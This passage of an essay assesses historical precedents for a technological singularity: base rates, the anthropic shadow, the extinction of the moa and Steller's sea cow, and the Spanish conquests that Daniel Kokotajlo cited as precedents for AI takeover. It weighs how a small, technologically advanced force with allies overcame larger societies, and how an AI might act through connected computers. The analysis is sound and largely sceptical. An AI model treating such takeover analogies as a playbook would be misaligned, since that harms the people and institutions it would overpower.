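A base rate is still a useful place to start, but the choice of base rate strongly affects the conclusion. Suppose new evidence about AI is ten times as likely if a singularity is coming as if it is not. Someone who started at 3.7 percent should now believe the chance is about 28 percent, while someone who started at 0.03 percent should believe it is about 0.3 percent. Their estimates still differ by a factor of more than 80, even though they agree about the new evidence. Neither figure settles the matter, because the historical record doesn't show which reference class to use.

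### Events that leave no observers

A species can never find in its own past a catastrophe that wiped it out, however common such catastrophes are. In a 2010 article, Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argued that people will therefore underestimate the frequency of disasters that would have prevented them from existing, an effect they called the "anthropic shadow".

Suppose a disaster strikes half of a thousand inhabited planets and kills everyone on 90 percent of the planets it strikes. Populations survive on the 500 planets that had no disaster and on 50 of those that did. Only 50 of the 550 surviving populations, or about 9 percent, find a disaster in their past, although each planet had a 50 percent chance of one. If the disaster always killed everyone, no surviving population would find one in its past.

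Vinge allowed for human extinction. The lack of a past human extinction is not good evidence that one is unlikely, because nobody would be left to record it. This argument helps Kurzweil much less, because people would survive the singularity he expects and could write about it.

The shadow probably matters little here, even for Vinge. Archaeologists and historians have independent reasons to think that nobody in an earlier century had a computer, which is a simpler explanation for the lack of past singularities. And if a record cannot show an event, that is no reason to think the event is likely.

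### The rise of humans

Vinge's own precedent for the singularity was the rise of humans within the animal kingdom, which was extremely slow for the people living through it. Our species existed for well over 200,000 years before anyone farmed, and few people in that time can have noticed any lasting change in how their community lived.

Other animals often had much less time. Polynesian settlers reached New Zealand in about 1300 and found nine species of moa, large flightless birds with few natural enemies. All nine seem to have died out within about two centuries. The naturalist Georg Steller described a giant sea cow in the North Pacific in 1741, and hunters killed the last known one 27 years later, in 1768. This change was a turning point for the sea cow by any test, since it was fast, permanent and affected the entire population, but the hunters went through nothing comparable.

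Whether a change is fast depends on how quickly those affected can adapt. People could improve their weapons and boats much faster than moas could evolve. If machines could improve themselves much faster than people can learn, humans might be in the same position as the moas.

The precedent also gives sceptics some support, because humans had roughly their present brains for most of those 300,000 years and still had little power over the world. They lacked accumulated knowledge and tools. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly say that human ability comes more from mastering tools than from biology. A very intelligent machine might likewise need a long time to gain power. But it would start with more knowledge than early humans had, since developers already train AI models on much of what people have written. Unlike moas, people can also see what is coming and decide to slow it down.

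### The Spanish conquests

The conquests of Mexico and Peru show how sudden change can be within a single species. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, fell in August 1521. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro, with 168 men, captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa. In a 2020 essay, Daniel Kokotajlo, later a co-author of *AI 2027*, cited both conquests as precedents for an AI takeover, along with Afonso de Albuquerque's small Portuguese forces, which seized ports around the Indian Ocean in the early sixteenth century. He argued that a modest lead in technology, combined with experience and cunning, had been enough for small groups to overcome much larger societies.

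Steel swords, horses and guns had spread through Europe over centuries, which fits premise 1. People in Mexico met them all within a few weeks. A technology that spreads gradually can therefore still come as a sudden shock to people it has not yet reached. The haves-first pattern makes such shocks more likely because it leaves some groups far ahead of others.

Historians object that technology explains only part of what happened. In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), Matthew Restall emphasises that many thousands of Tlaxcalans and other local enemies of the Aztecs fought alongside Cortés and greatly outnumbered his own men. Smallpox reached Tenochtitlan in 1520 and killed the new emperor and many of his subjects. Pizarro arrived in Peru at the end of a civil war. The conquests were also less complete than the dates suggest, since an Inca state held out until 1572 and the last independent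 Maya kingdom until 1697.

Disease is the most serious objection, because AI has no obvious equivalent. Kokotajlo answered with the case of Afonso, whose opponents had long been exposed to the same diseases as the Portuguese. But Afonso took ports and fortresses, not a whole empire. The objection about allies is weaker. The Tlaxcalans joined Cortés for their own reasons and helped bring in a power they later could not control, and people or governments might similarly give a useful AI power over their rivals.

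The three conquerors are also a sample selected for success. In 1528 Pánfilo de Narváez marched into Florida with about 300 men and similar weapons, and only four of them reached Mexico. Counting such failures would make the advantage smaller. The advantage could also shrink over time. The Mapuche of southern Chile learned to fight on horseback within a few decades and stayed largely independent until the 1880s.

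These cases are therefore weak evidence that AI will overpower anyone, but they do show that a technology can spread gradually and still bring sudden change to some people. The outcome depended on whether one side had time to adopt the new technology before the other could use it decisively.

### Which predictions the premises still count against

The two historical premises have very different force against the different predictions that people call a singularity:

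| Prediction | Premise 1: technologies spread gradually | Premise 2: no brief event has changed bodies or minds |
|---|---|---|
| Good: machines design ever better machines | Little force, except where progress needs new factories | None |
| Vinge: superhuman intelligence changes the world within weeks or months | Some force, wherever change needs people to adopt or build things | Some force against altered humans, none against machines |
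| Kurzweil: brains connected to AI by 2045 | Strong against most people having this by then | Some force |
| Popular version: bodies, families, governments and economies all change very fast | Strong | Strong |

Premise 1 counts most against Kurzweil's date of 2045. If a working brain interface went on sale in 2035, it would have ten years to spread. Personal computers took an average of 14 years just to arrive in a country, and nobody needed surgery or a medical regulator's approval to use one. A few rich people could have brain interfaces by 2045, but the technology would have to spread exceptionally fast for most of humanity to have them.

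Premise 2 is less of a problem for Kurzweil than one might expect, because an interface, like antibiotics, would not have to wait for a new generation. History is a good reason to ask for evidence that such a device can greatly improve a healthy brain, but it does not establish a minimum time for the change.

The case against Vinge depends largely on what the new intelligence would do. If it had to cure diseases or rebuild cities, it would need trials, materials and permission, and a month would be far too short. If it could act through already connected computers or existing weapons, the slow spread of earlier technologies would offer little protection. The tendency of new technologies to reach the haves first is no protection either, since a few organisations already get the strongest models' cyber capabilities before everyone else.
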